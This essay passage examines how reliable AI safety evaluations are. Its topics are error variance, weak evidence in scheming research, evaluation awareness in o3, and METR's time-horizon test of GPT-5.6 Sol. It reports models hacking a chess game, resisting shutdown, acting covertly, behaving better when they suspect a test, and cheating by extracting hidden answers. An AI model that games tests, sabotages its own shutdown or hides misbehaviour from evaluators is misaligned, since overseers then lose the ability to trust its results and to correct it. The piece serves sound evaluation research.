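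Suppose two coding systems face the same ten checks in every run, and each fails 10% of them on average. System A always fails the tenth check and passes the others. System B fails every check in a random tenth of its runs. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, both have an average squared error of 0.1. All of A's error is bias. B's average result on each check is 0.1, so its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. B's error-incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, is therefore 90%, although it fails as often as A.

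Hägele and colleagues applied this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, coding problems and questions about AI risk. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so it did not arise only because hard questions take longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time the researchers asked it an open question about being disconnected.

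Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend for hard questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that future systems will sometimes cause the equivalent of industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

That prediction goes further than the measurements. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both the random and consistent parts of the error fall. If a model's error drops from 40% to 10% and the share from variance rises from 50% to 80%, the random part falls from 20 to 8 percentage points and the consistent part from 20 to 2. The result also depends on what the researcher scores. A burglar who tries a different window each night looks inconsistent if the researcher scores his choice of window, even though he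 attempts a burglary every night. In most of the tasks, the model was trying to find a correct answer, so the results provide little evidence about a system that has some other aim. The models also date from 2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since.

Still, the distinction matters for the tester with 1,000 clean results. System B would fail some tests in almost any set, because it fails at the same rate everywhere. System A would pass every test if the set happened to leave out the tenth check. A consistent failure that occurs only in certain situations is much easier to miss than random failures, whose rate is easy to estimate even though individual failures are hard to predict.

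### One behaviour, several explanations

Even when a system misbehaves repeatedly in a test, the tester has to decide which disposition the test revealed. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange.

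Summerfield and colleagues think work on scheming has similar faults, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretations. One study reported that AI models hacked a chess program to avoid losing. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although a bad move would look the same.

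In other experiments, researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and also to allow someone to shut it down. If the model sometimes avoids the shutdown, a reader may interpret this as an instinct for self-preservation. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a harmless subject, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If the model is inconsistent in the same way, conflicting instructions are enough to explain the shutdown result.

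They appeal to parsimony, the principle that researchers should not credit an animal or a machine with complex thought if a simpler explanation is available. As with Hubble's straight line, parsimony settles only which explanation to test first. Unity does not decide between the explanations either, because "the model schemes" and "the model plays whatever part the prompt suggests" would each account for lying, sabotage and deliberate underperformance with one disposition. The experiment with desserts is useful because the two explanations predict different results.

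Gupta and colleagues describe the same problem of underdetermination, in which several explanations fit the same observations. Apparent scheming could come from ambiguous instructions, role-play, a learned habit of finishing tasks, or a goal of the system's own. In one case, researchers reported that models sabotaged their own shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later traced much of this behaviour to unclear instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

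A related question is whether a test measures what it is named after, which is called construct validity. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of language model benchmarks in which four of the nine safety benchmarks did not define what they were meant to measure, and eight had no human results for comparison. They also checked a deception benchmark themselves and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to tell whether an answer was deceptive, although its creators had reported 97.1% agreement with human raters.

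How answers are scored adds more uncertainty. In most studies of emergent misalignment, another language model judges whether each answer is harmful. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, the misalignment rate varied from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of 5% after training on bad advice therefore means little without a comparison that uses the same model and judge, and harmless but equally unusual data. The 20% that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o is harder to dismiss for this reason, especially since their control model, trained on insecure code that users had asked for, did not show the effect.

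### Precaution without belief

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that, because scheming could be catastrophic, people should accept weak evidence of it while there is still time to act. They answer that researchers who let the stakes influence how they read the evidence will fall into groupthink and confirmation bias and damage the field's credibility.

Both sides are right if they separate what to believe from what to do. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 2% chance that a system is scheming, that the resulting harm would be a loss of 1,000 units, and that extra monitoring would prevent it but use 5 units. The expected loss without monitoring is 20 units, so monitoring is justified as a precaution even though the tester is 98% sure that it is unnecessary.

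The calculation works only if the 2% is an honest estimate. If the tester raised it to 20% because the harm would be so great, the calculation would count the harm twice and justify spending up to 200 units. The argument from precaution therefore depends on the careful evidence that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. It also cannot show whether monitoring is worthwhile when the tester cannot say whether the probability is 2% or 0.002%.

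### Tests that a system can recognize

If a system can tell tests from ordinary use, its ordinary use may go entirely untested. Suppose it does something harmful in 0.1% of the situations it takes for tests and in 5% of the others. If it always tells the two apart, 1,000 tests will produce about one failure, while 1,000 ordinary uses will produce about 50. Running more tests of the same kind will give a more precise estimate of the 0.1% rate but will not measure the 5% rate.

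In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for scheming, reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. In tests, the rate of these actions fell from about 13% to 0.4%. But the model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers found that covert actions became rarer when the model treated a situation as a test and more common when it did not, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognizing the tests.

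A few months before, Summerfield and colleagues had criticized earlier work on evaluation awareness, in which models did better than chance at identifying which conversation transcripts came from evaluations. They objected that sorting transcripts is different from knowing that one is being tested. A network can tell indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. This is a fair objection to the word "awareness", but it applies less to the results from Apollo Research and OpenAI, which concern how the model acted. If behaviour depends on signs of a test, a tester's figures will be misleading whether or not the system knows, in a fuller sense, that it is being tested.

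Evaluation awareness also shows that test results can be unreliable even when a system is unified. A single disposition, "behave well when this looks like a test", might govern everything the system does, and its test results would still be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The tester with 1,000 clean results needs the stronger assumption that the disposition does not depend on anything that distinguishes the tests from ordinary use.

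### What a single score assumes

Tests of ability rely on similar assumptions. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on software tasks of different lengths. It tried to estimate the system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the system completes half the time. The system often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Its estimate depended on how it treated these attempts:

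| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how testers score cheating. Suppose a system attempts a long task ten times: it succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and tries to cheat four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same ten runs can therefore put the task below, at or above the 50% success rate that defines the time horizon.

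Counting cheating as failure measures how often the system does the work as intended, but it may underrate a system that could have solved the task honestly and took a shortcut. Counting it as success measures how often the system gets the result by any means the test environment allows, including means that may not exist elsewhere. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the remaining ones are typical, and it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

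The choice of rule can change how systems rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the figure of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. To judge the system's ability, METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. These suggested that the system was not far beyond the best existing ones.

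The single time-horizon figure also combines an ability, how often a system can finish a long task, with a disposition, how often it cheats. METR notes that the wording of the instructions may affect the cheating. The instructions and the opportunities to cheat are different in an office, so someone who wants to know what the system will do there would learn more from the two rates than from any one time horizon.

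METR found the cheating partly reassuring. It argued that because people had noticed this open misbehaviour, they would probably also notice more serious tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. That inference makes its own assumption of unity, that a method that catches careless cheating will also catch careful concealment, and this may be false. METR recognizes the problem. It observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment, and it says that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could then mean either that a system is safer or that its problems are better hidden. METR says that telling these apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.
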